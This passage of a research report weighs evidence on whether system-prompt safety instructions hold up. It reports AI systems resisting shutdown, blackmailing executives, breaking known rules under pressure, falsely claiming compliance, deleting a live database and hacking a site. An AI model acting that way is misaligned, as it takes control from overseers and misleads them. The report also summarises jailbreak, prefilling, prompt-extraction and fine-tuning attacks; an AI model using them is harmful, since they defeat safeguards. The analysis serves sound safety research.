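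The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of this decline. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 80 rules as with 10, and failures were independent, the share of perfect essays would have been:

0.938⁸ ≈ 0.60

The actual share was zero, so the model probably also became less reliable on individual rules. Harder rules can't be the cause, because Eliav's longer lists had a larger share of easy rules.

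Models have become much better at following simpler rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes Arize's repeat of the test in May 2026, in which newer models included all 500. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included 99% when the list had 5,000 words. Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents, but it reproduced the 2025 results on three of the original models before testing newer ones.

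The two 2026 results are compatible. Arize counted the share of words included, so a model that scores 99% on 5,000 words has still missed 50. Eliav counted only essays that followed every rule, and his rules also included exact word ranges and paragraph counts. Neither test involves the judgement a safety instruction often requires, such as deciding whether a question about medicines is really a request for a dose.

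Many safety instructions are prohibitions, which models seem to follow more reliably than other rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas every time and a ban on certain words 95% of the time, but met one type of character-count rule only 62% of the time. In a 2026 study by Mittal, reviewed in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models had to follow format rules while solving other problems. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with rules about how to end a reply fell by up to half. These results are encouraging, but a ban on commas is much easier to apply than a ban on dangerous advice.

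Instructions can also conflict with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that growing tension between instructions was an important reason why models followed fewer of them as the number rose. A prompt that tells a chatbot both "Always answer the question fully" and "Do not state a dose" contains such a conflict. A developer that adds a sales or style instruction may therefore weaken a safety instruction without changing its wording.

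Developers sometimes put the most important rules first. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found some support for this practice. Models missed words listed later more often than those listed earlier, especially with 150 to 200 rules, but the advantage of an early position shrank in longer lists. The placement of the whole list also matters, and its effect differs between models. With 160 rules, Eliav found that moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7 and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. A developer can't assume that a rule will work best in the system prompt just because the model's maker gives that position more authority.

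### Long conversations and long documents

A tester who asks one question and reads one answer will miss failures that appear later in a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. The simulated user stated style and format rules taken from real conversations, such as a ban on pronouns, and another model judged whether each reply complied.

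Average compliance fell by 26% by the last turn when models had one rule from the start, by 38% when they had three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user added the rules one at a time. With one rule, compliance by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by at most 12%. In a separate check, the judge wrongly marked about one in nine compliant replies as non-compliant. These errors probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were, but are less likely to explain why compliance fell over time.

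These were users' style rules, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a developer's safety instruction. But they show why a test should last as long as real conversations. A chatbot that passes a thousand one-question tests could still start giving doses an hour into a conversation.

Long documents can also affect safety. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,543 harmful requests and paired each with a related text (5,424 words on average). For example, they paired a request for ways to take part in the cocaine trade with an article about the trade's finances. The requests did not use jailbreaks. The researchers tested each request both before and after the document, and counted a model as safe only if both replies were safe.

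GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of the requests when they were given alone, but only 40.4% when they were given with the documents. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since the model then had to give two safe replies instead of one. If each reply had been safe 73.7% of the time, independently, both would have been safe 54% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so the documents probably made GPT-4o less safe. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell from 89.9% to 77.7%, the same calculation gives 81%, so the stricter scoring could explain most of the fall.

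Lu and colleagues then added safety prompts to four of the models, in one of the few published ablations of a safety instruction. They tried Self-Reminder, which reminds the model to behave responsibly, and a stronger prompt called Goal Prioritization. The table shows how often the models were safe with long documents.

| Model | No safety prompt | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
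| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% |

The stronger prompt cut GPT-4o's unsafe results from about 60% to 5%, and a regulator that gave such a prompt no credit would be ignoring good evidence. But with the same prompt, the Qwen model was still unsafe in a quarter of cases. Every request in the set is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A developer would also need to run harmless requests to check that the model still answers them.

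### Does attention to early text fade?

One proposed explanation for these declines is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. The model gives each earlier token *i* a score *aᵢ*, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

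Suppose a system prompt has 500 tokens and every token in the context gets the same attention score. The prompt receives half the attention weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.5% in a context of 100,000. To keep half the weight in the longer context, the prompt's tokens would need scores about 5.3 higher than the rest. Training can teach a model to score important instructions this highly, but nothing guarantees that it will.

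Some experiments fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues describe cases in which a model complied with a harmful request placed before a long document but refused the same request placed after it. They suggest the document distracted the model from the harm. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test in which models followed 81% of standing requirements at the first turn of a conversation and 64% at the twentieth. When the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, compliance rose by an average of 22 percentage points, which suggests that the models could follow the requirements but had trouble finding them.

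Other evidence suggests that fading attention is only part of the explanation. Mu and colleagues directly raised the attention weights on the system prompt and saw little improvement. Kutomanov also describes work by Wang and Sun in which models had to remember the latest value of each of several changing items. Accuracy fell as the number of items rose, even when text length stayed the same, so competing information may matter as well as distance.

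Even without settling this question, a developer can have its software repeat the safety instruction near the end of a long context, and can then measure whether that helps. If it does, regulators should credit the improvement only to products that repeat the instruction.

### Agents that know the rule and break it

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by sending emails or changing files. It can do damage before anyone reads its output. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models control of email at fictional companies and a reason to cause harm, such as a plan to replace them. Some models blackmailed an executive. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it less common but did not stop it.

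To study shutdown resistance, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models disabled the shutdown so they could finish. They did this less often when told to allow the shutdown. However, they obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, even though the instruction hierarchy is supposed to give the system prompt priority.

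*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of newer models, ran 12 open models through 97 scenarios of ordinary office work at seven invented organisations, for a total of 13,968 runs. In each scenario with a rule, the agent can't fully complete its task without breaking the rule. For example, it may have to pay out a research grant with only one of the two required signatures. The right response is to do what it can, stop and report back.

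The researchers varied where the agent learned the rule, either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request pointed to. They also varied how much pressure the agent was under to finish. In the higher-pressure runs, the system prompt and the user's message told the agent to keep going until the task was done, and the software sent up to six automated reminders if the agent stopped early. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, averaged over the 12 models.

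| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rule before they broke it, so forgetting doesn't explain these failures. In 98.3% of violations of a document's rule under pressure, the rule's text had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. In a sample that another model reviewed, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before 89% of such violations. When Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, handled the grant payment, it stopped twice. After the second reminder, it noted that an emergency option was only for re-sending payments that the bank had returned, then used that option. When the user had stated the same rule, the model followed it through all six reminders.

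Lee and colleagues didn't test rules in the system prompt, which are probably more like rules in the user's request because both reach the model as instructions. Their result does raise concern about prompts that say only "Follow the company's refund policy" and leave the policy in a file. An auditor can't tell from such a prompt whether the agent treats the file as binding.

The study also shows that one line in a system prompt can undermine another. Developers often tell agents to keep working until a task is complete, which makes them more useful. Half of the additional violations under pressure happened before the software had sent any reminder, when the agent had only the initial instructions to finish. A developer that tests a safety instruction without its usual "keep going" line could therefore overestimate how reliably agents will follow it.

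Models differ widely, which averages don't show. When the rule was in a document and the model was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1% of runs and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke it in 90%. Several models also misreported what they had done. In 12 of 19 reviewed runs where Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B broke the rule, it claimed to have complied. Developers should therefore count violations from the tools' logs, as Lee and colleagues did, rather than from the agent's reports.

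*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lee et al., 2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios where rules in the system prompt conflict with a performance target. It is designed to detect agents that understand a rule but break it to improve their results.

### Are the scenarios too artificial?

Critics of such tests object that researchers design the scenarios to produce failures. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were contrived and left the models few good options, and said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. It presented the work as a way to find problems before they cause harm.

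The objection applies to *Unfinished-Bench* too, although its tasks are more mundane. Every scenario with a rule sets the rule against the goal. The people who could approve an exception are always away, and the agent has no way to send them a request. In real work, most tasks involve no such conflict, and an agent can often ask someone. The 8.5% is therefore the chance of a violation once a conflict has arisen. To estimate how often violations would happen in a product, a developer also needs to know how common conflicts are:

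P(violation) = P(conflict) × P(violation | conflict)

If one task in 200 involved a conflict, the model would violate its instructions in about four of every 10,000 tasks. That may be acceptable for a calendar assistant but not for an agent that makes payments. Artificial tests can measure how often a model violates its instructions when there is a conflict, but estimating how often conflicts occur requires records of real use.

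In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, even though he had told it not to make changes without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company separated customers' test databases from their live ones so that the protection no longer depended on the agent obeying an instruction.

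The agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was being tested, not deployed, but the cause of its behavior was similar to the pressure in *Unfinished-Bench*. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which found that agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly used prohibited methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

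## Do safety instructions hold when someone tries to defeat or remove them?

A person who wants a model to break a safety instruction can delete the instruction or try to get the model to ignore it. A developer therefore needs evidence about whether people's access to the model lets them delete the instruction, and about how reliably the model follows it under pressure.

### Who can delete the instruction?

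People reach a model by four main routes, and control of the prompt differs between them.

| Route to the model | Who writes the system prompt | Who can delete a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer, but normally not users |
| Developer's API | The customer, though the developer may add its own text | The customer, except for text the developer adds |
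| Another company's product | That company | The company, but normally not its users |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, who can also fine-tune away its trained refusals |

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the first two routes. It tested the model through the API with no system prompt, and on claude.ai with a nearly final version of the production prompt. Both sets of results leave out extra safeguards such as real-time monitoring.

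| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Child safety conversations handled appropriately throughout | 86% | 99% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |

In the child safety conversations, a simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm. Through the API, without the system prompt, 14% of conversations went wrong, compared with 1% on claude.ai, with the prompt. Anthropic credits the prompt's safety instructions, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the model always reasons before answering on claude.ai, while the API figures combine runs with and without reasoning.

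Anthropic encourages API customers to add comparable safeguards if their users may include minors or bad actors, but a customer that ignores this advice gets the model shown in the first column. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest models had some worse results on self-harm and child safety, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with them. It was also working on fixes in training, which would help API customers too.

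Someone who controls the prompt can also add harmful instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

A test in the developer's app doesn't show that a downloaded model is safe. The test measures replies given the developer's prompt *s* and the weights *θ*, but someone who downloads the model receives *θ* and chooses *s*. The developer can publish a recommended prompt with the weights, but a person planning to misuse the model has no reason to use that prompt.

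The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) simulates a motivated attacker by testing proprietary models through their makers' own endpoints and open-weight models locally, without safety filters. A regulator could likewise require a separate result for each way the public can access a model.

### What happens when a user keeps asking?

A user who can't delete an instruction can still repeat a request. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) measured how three open-weight models responded to such persistence. A second copy of each model played a user pursuing one harmful goal, either medical guidance that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. A separate classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the table shows the average share labelled safe.

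| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Salmani and Lewis found that in one run of the Llama model on the medical request, safe replies fell to roughly 45% by the eleventh turn. They count messages from both sides, so that turn is the model's sixth reply.

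The study describes no safety instruction, so these figures measure the models' trained refusals and don't show whether an instruction would have slowed the decline. The models are also fairly small, and the study covers only two requests and relies on one classifier. However, the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as less harmful as the conversation went on, while it rated the model's replies as more harmful. This suggests that the earlier conversation affected the replies, although a harmless-looking message can still pursue a harmful goal.

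*TAF-MED* (2026), which also studies refusals, found a faster decline when users said they planned to treat themselves. Across 4,000 conversations, unsafe medical guidance rose from 26.4% of first replies to 63.0% of second replies, then fell to 53.1% of third replies. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one.

Larger models can have the same problem. Cisco compared 15 proprietary models and found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time in a single message and 11.16% over several. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. But three Amazon models resisted attacks better over several messages than in one. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. These comparisons are between models, so they don't measure what a system prompt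 instruction adds.

### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested instructions directly. They put three secrets in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, and added different defences. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and revised its approach based on the replies.

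Without a defence, the model revealed its full prompt almost immediately. After 25 rounds, every defence based on instructions had leaked something, but none had failed completely. The attacker then continued for up to 500 rounds. A plain rule against revealing credentials failed completely at round 49. The most durable defence, which put security rules at both the start and end of the prompt, failed completely at round 277. A developer that stopped testing after 25 rounds would have missed these complete failures.

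The researchers found no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter blocked replies containing text from the prompt. But they checked for leaks the same way, by searching for matching text, so a secret in a disguised form could have escaped both the filter and the count. Some of the researchers also work for Swept AI, whose tools the paper recommends.

One of the paper's results also complicates its conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With all the defences except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a whole secret. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30. Instructions may be useful as part of a larger set of defences, though the set tested here also included screening of users' messages.

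In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences based on prompting, but when the researchers adapted the attacks, they succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defence used a safety prompt that its designers had optimised against known jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks beat it at least 96% of the time. Grok 4's reported 2% on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how its prompt would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

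A fixed test usually reports the average success rate over a list of *n* attacks. If *p(a)* is the chance that attack *a* works, the test measures the first quantity below, while a determined attacker cares about the second:

average over the list = (1/n) Σᵢ p(aᵢ)

best available attack = maxₐ p(a)

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 known attacks and ten of them work every time. The developer can truthfully report a 1% attack success rate, but an attacker who finds one of those ten can keep using it. The attacker can also look for attacks that aren't on the list. The developer may have revised its prompt specifically to stop the listed attacks, in which case the test results are a poor guide to how well the prompt stops new ones.

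An adaptive test tries to estimate how well safety instructions hold against someone trying to defeat them. The tester proposes attacks, scores the replies and revises the most promising attempts. The result still depends on the tester's skill and budget, so a failure to break the defence shows only that this tester didn't find a way.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, which most people who misuse a chatbot don't have. Fixed tests can therefore be reasonable evidence about casual misuse, but they are much weaker evidence about risks such as biological weapons, where one persistent and capable attacker could do enormous damage. Adaptive attacks also broke defences based on training, so the paper doesn't support relying on training instead.

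### Do instructions stop common attacks?

Other studies find that instructions can block many attempts. *SafeRedirect* (2026) tested a protective system prompt against a failure in which models produce harmful content as part of completing a task. With the prompt, five models gave unsafe output less than 5% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 never did. But the rate was still 17.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.7% for MiniMax M2.7.

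Safety instructions may help less when a model is already careful. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' failures, adding safety instructions raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 5.5 points. The instructions raised the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by less than half a point and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's. A separate guardrail helped every model more than the instructions did, with gains of 2.8 to 7.7 points.

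*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) goes further and attributes agents' resistance to hostile text on web pages to their weights. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 with four kinds of system prompt, including one that warned that all page content was untrusted and one that told the model to follow any instructions on the page. No attack succeeded under any of the prompts. This is good evidence that these models didn't need the warning for these attacks, but it doesn't show whether the warning would help against stronger ones. The test was also small, with 24 episodes per model, so the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 12%.

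Instructions may also add protection when used with a filter. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), prompt rules and a guard model together cut attack success from 24.0% to 3.7%, more than the guard model did alone.

Training can also make the same instruction more effective. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Mini extra training on the instruction hierarchy, using the method in *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026). Its score on conflicts between developers' and users' instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

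### How well do complete systems hold up?

Most current attack results cover all of a product's safeguards at once. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

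| Model | Successes among 1,000 random combinations | Successes among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The lower bound of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which warns that a clean result does not certify a model as secure. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the excluded methods, an automated technique, in February 2026 and reports that it produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

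Filters probably explain much of the difference between the strongest systems and the models inside them. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak against the complete GPT-5.6 Sol system. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed. However, OpenAI's description of its safeguards lists trained refusals, classifiers and misuse detection, but not system prompts. Similarly, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports Anthropic's finding that automated hacking attempts succeeded 5.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 with its safeguards, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

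AISI's latest overall figures on safeguards come from its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. These figures cover safeguards as a whole, so they are not evidence that instructions contributed to the improvement.

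That progress is also uneven within a single model. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He said the difference arose because companies had invested in protecting against a narrow set of requests. A developer whose model strongly resists jailbreaks on biology therefore still has to test its instruction against the specific harm it wants credit for mitigating.

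## Are safety changes made by training more durable?

If a safety instruction fails under attack, or is lost when a customer writes its own prompt, the developer can try to train the same behaviour into the model. The change then applies in every product that uses those weights, which is an advantage over a prompt. But safety training can be shallow, and people who control the weights can often undo it easily, so regulators should not always give it more credit than a prompt.

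### How far into a reply does safety training reach?

In the models of 2023 and early 2024, safety training mostly changed the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers also tested the base model, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made each of its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful rate fell to 2.1%. Those few words had most of the effect of safety training, because text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

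The researchers also compared the two models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here *P(v)* is the probability the safety-trained model gives token *v*, and *Q(v)* is the base model's. Suppose the next token can only be one that starts a refusal or one that starts an answer. If the trained model gives the refusal token 99% and the base model gives it 20%, the divergence is about 1.54. If the figures are 52% and 50%, it is about 0.0008. Qi and colleagues found large divergences in the first few tokens of harmful answers and much smaller ones after that.

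A model is therefore much less likely to refuse once an attacker gets past the opening of its reply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling more tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack's success rate from near zero to over 50%.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, and traces this to how models are trained. People who write example replies rarely write one that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the grader has little to penalise. When the researchers added examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, training affected more of the reply, and the model often resisted attacks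 better.

Prompts may have the same weakness. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with a copy that had a safety prompt. The difference between them peaked in the first ten tokens of the reply and faded after about the thirtieth. Words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here", showed some of the largest differences. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is very small, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that training and prompting inherently differ in depth.

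Newer training methods affect model behaviour further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a method that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies. It also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

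*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model's safety behaviour can be shallow even when the model has internal information about whether its reply is harmful. The further a harmful reply went, the more clearly the model's internal activations separated it from harmless text. But this signal was clear mainly when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A company that runs its own model could use the signal to catch a harmful reply partway through, but someone running a downloaded copy could omit the check.

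### How easily can fine-tuning remove it?

Qi and colleagues tested how much training it takes to undo safety training by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each update used 64 examples, so the six updates used only 384, counting repeats. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

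Removing refusals of this kind from a downloaded model is therefore only a little harder than deleting a prompt. It can also happen by accident. Earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken safety training, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents could lose a safeguard without noticing.

Developers can make safety changes much harder to remove by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns. Filtering this data is a training-level change. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training set. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed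 the documents flagged in the last phase of training and put back the ones it judged harmless.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers over 10,000 steps, which took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about the removed topics. By contrast, they report that people could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

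The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Data filtering also has limits. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the context, the filtered models used it and answered well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tried resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological weapons, which is only a rough proxy for the ability to make one. Filtering is also better suited to removing dangerous facts than to preventing bad conduct. xAI wanted Grok 4's prompt to make the model honest, and it is hard to see which documents a developer could delete to achieve that.

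### How can a developer train a prompt into a model?

Context distillation builds a prompt's effect into a model by training it to behave as if the prompt were there. Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), partly because a long prompt takes up context space and wastes computation. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), their prompt consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant always behaved as they wanted.

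Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had a model answer questions with instructions in its context, then fine-tuned the same model to give those answers without the instructions. Wallace and colleagues (2024) did much the same, removing the system message before training a model on its own good answers.

In a newer version, the model learns from replies it writes without the prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe a procedure that works like this:

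1. The developer makes two copies of a model, a teacher that receives the system prompt and a student that doesn't.
2. The student replies to a user's message.
3. The teacher reads the student's reply and, at each token, computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
4. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After many rounds, the developer deploys the student without the prompt.

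With *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's message and *y* for the reply, the algorithm tries to minimise this quantity, averaged over the tokens of the reply:

KL( P(· | u, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) ‖ P(· | s, u, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ₀) )

Training changes the student's weights *θ* and keeps the teacher's weights *θ₀* fixed. Only the teacher receives the prompt *s*. If the divergence reached zero for every message, the student would behave without the prompt exactly as the teacher does with it.

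Ye and colleagues tried this with a safety prompt for recognising harmful text, such as hate speech. The table shows the share of 500 test messages that each model classified correctly.

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | After distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

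Training worked better than prompting on all three models. But unlike the prompted models, the distilled models had practised on messages from the same datasets, so some of the gain may come from practice. For the two larger models, the gap is only about five points, and with 500 messages some of that could be chance. The models were also tested on spotting harmful text, so the results don't show whether a distilled model would be better at refusing to write it.

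Fu and colleagues used a similar method to teach refusals. To choose a prompt for the teacher, they measured each candidate's "flip rate", the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply without the prompt and a safe one with it. This is close to an ablation. They trained three models with three prompts whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. For all three models, prompts with higher flip rates led to safer behavior after training. Ablating an instruction may therefore also help a developer predict whether that instruction is worth training into the weights.

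Developers who train on a prompt and then keep it in place as a backup can make the model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the original prompt or hint back after distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks. In eight of them, accuracy fell, and the models often missed questions they had answered correctly without it. Extra training to keep the answers stable reduced this problem in 12 of the 14 cases.

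The experiments covered classification, medical questions, games and maths, so it's unclear whether a safety instruction could make a trained model comply with more harmful requests. But a regulator shouldn't simply add the credit for a prompt to the credit for training. The developer would need to test the model with neither measure, each one alone, and both together.

Snell and colleagues point out that a developer can also use distillation to train in new instructions that overwrite old ones. This is useful for repairs, but it means a behaviour trained into one version may not persist in the next.

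### What happens when researchers compare them directly?

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared system prompts with small trained add-ons. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, including stories and conversations in which someone asks for difficult advice. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. The model also wrote a similar set based on a neutral handbook about careful work. The researchers trained one add-on on each set, then subtracted the neutral add-on from the other to remove effects of style and format. They call the result a constitutional adapter.

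One kind of adapter adjusts the model's weights, and the other adjusts its internal activations as it runs. The researchers compared both with two system prompts: a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and a roughly 7,700-token summary of the constitution. The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The table gives failure rates, averaged for this report from the individual results and, for the adapters, over three training runs.

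| Defence | Fixed jailbreaks | Attacks over many turns | Agent leaks information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 97% | 39% |
| Short safety prompt | 13% | 93% | 41% |
| Constitution summary as prompt | 12% | 95% | 21% |
| Adapter on activations | 11% | 67% | 3% |
| Adapter on weights | 4% | 67% | 3% |

The prompts did about as well as the adapter on activations against fixed jailbreaks in short contexts, but they barely helped against attackers who adapted over many turns. In the leaking test, an email agent could achieve its goal or avoid shutdown by revealing embarrassing information. The summary of the constitution halved the rate of leaking, while the short prompt made no clear difference.

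The researchers then inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and one type of jailbreak. As the inserted text grew longer, the prompts protected the model less, until it did worse with a prompt than without one. Both adapters, which act at every token regardless of the conversation's length, kept working. This result is consistent with evidence that models follow early instructions less reliably in long contexts, but it comes from a single family of attacks.

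The adapters had drawbacks that the prompts mostly avoided. On a coding benchmark, the model solved 46% of tasks with no defence, 44% with the short prompt, 38% with the adapter on activations and 25% with the adapter on weights. Both adapters also made the model refuse more harmless requests. About two thirds of the multi-turn attacks still succeeded.

The effect of training also depended on the random seed. On one type of jailbreak, the adapter on activations cut the success rate by 12 percentage points in one training run and by 51 in another that differed only in its seed. A developer that retrains a safeguard with the same recipe therefore has to test it again. Add-ons trained only on the neutral handbook, which had no safety content, raised the success rate of an automated attack from 44% to almost 100%.

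The study doesn't compare adapters with safety training that changes all of a model's weights, and the largest model it tests has only 8 billion weights. It also assumes that the provider controls the running model. An adapter resists pressure better than a prompt does, but anyone who downloads the weights could leave out either one just as easily.

### Can training teach the wrong lesson?

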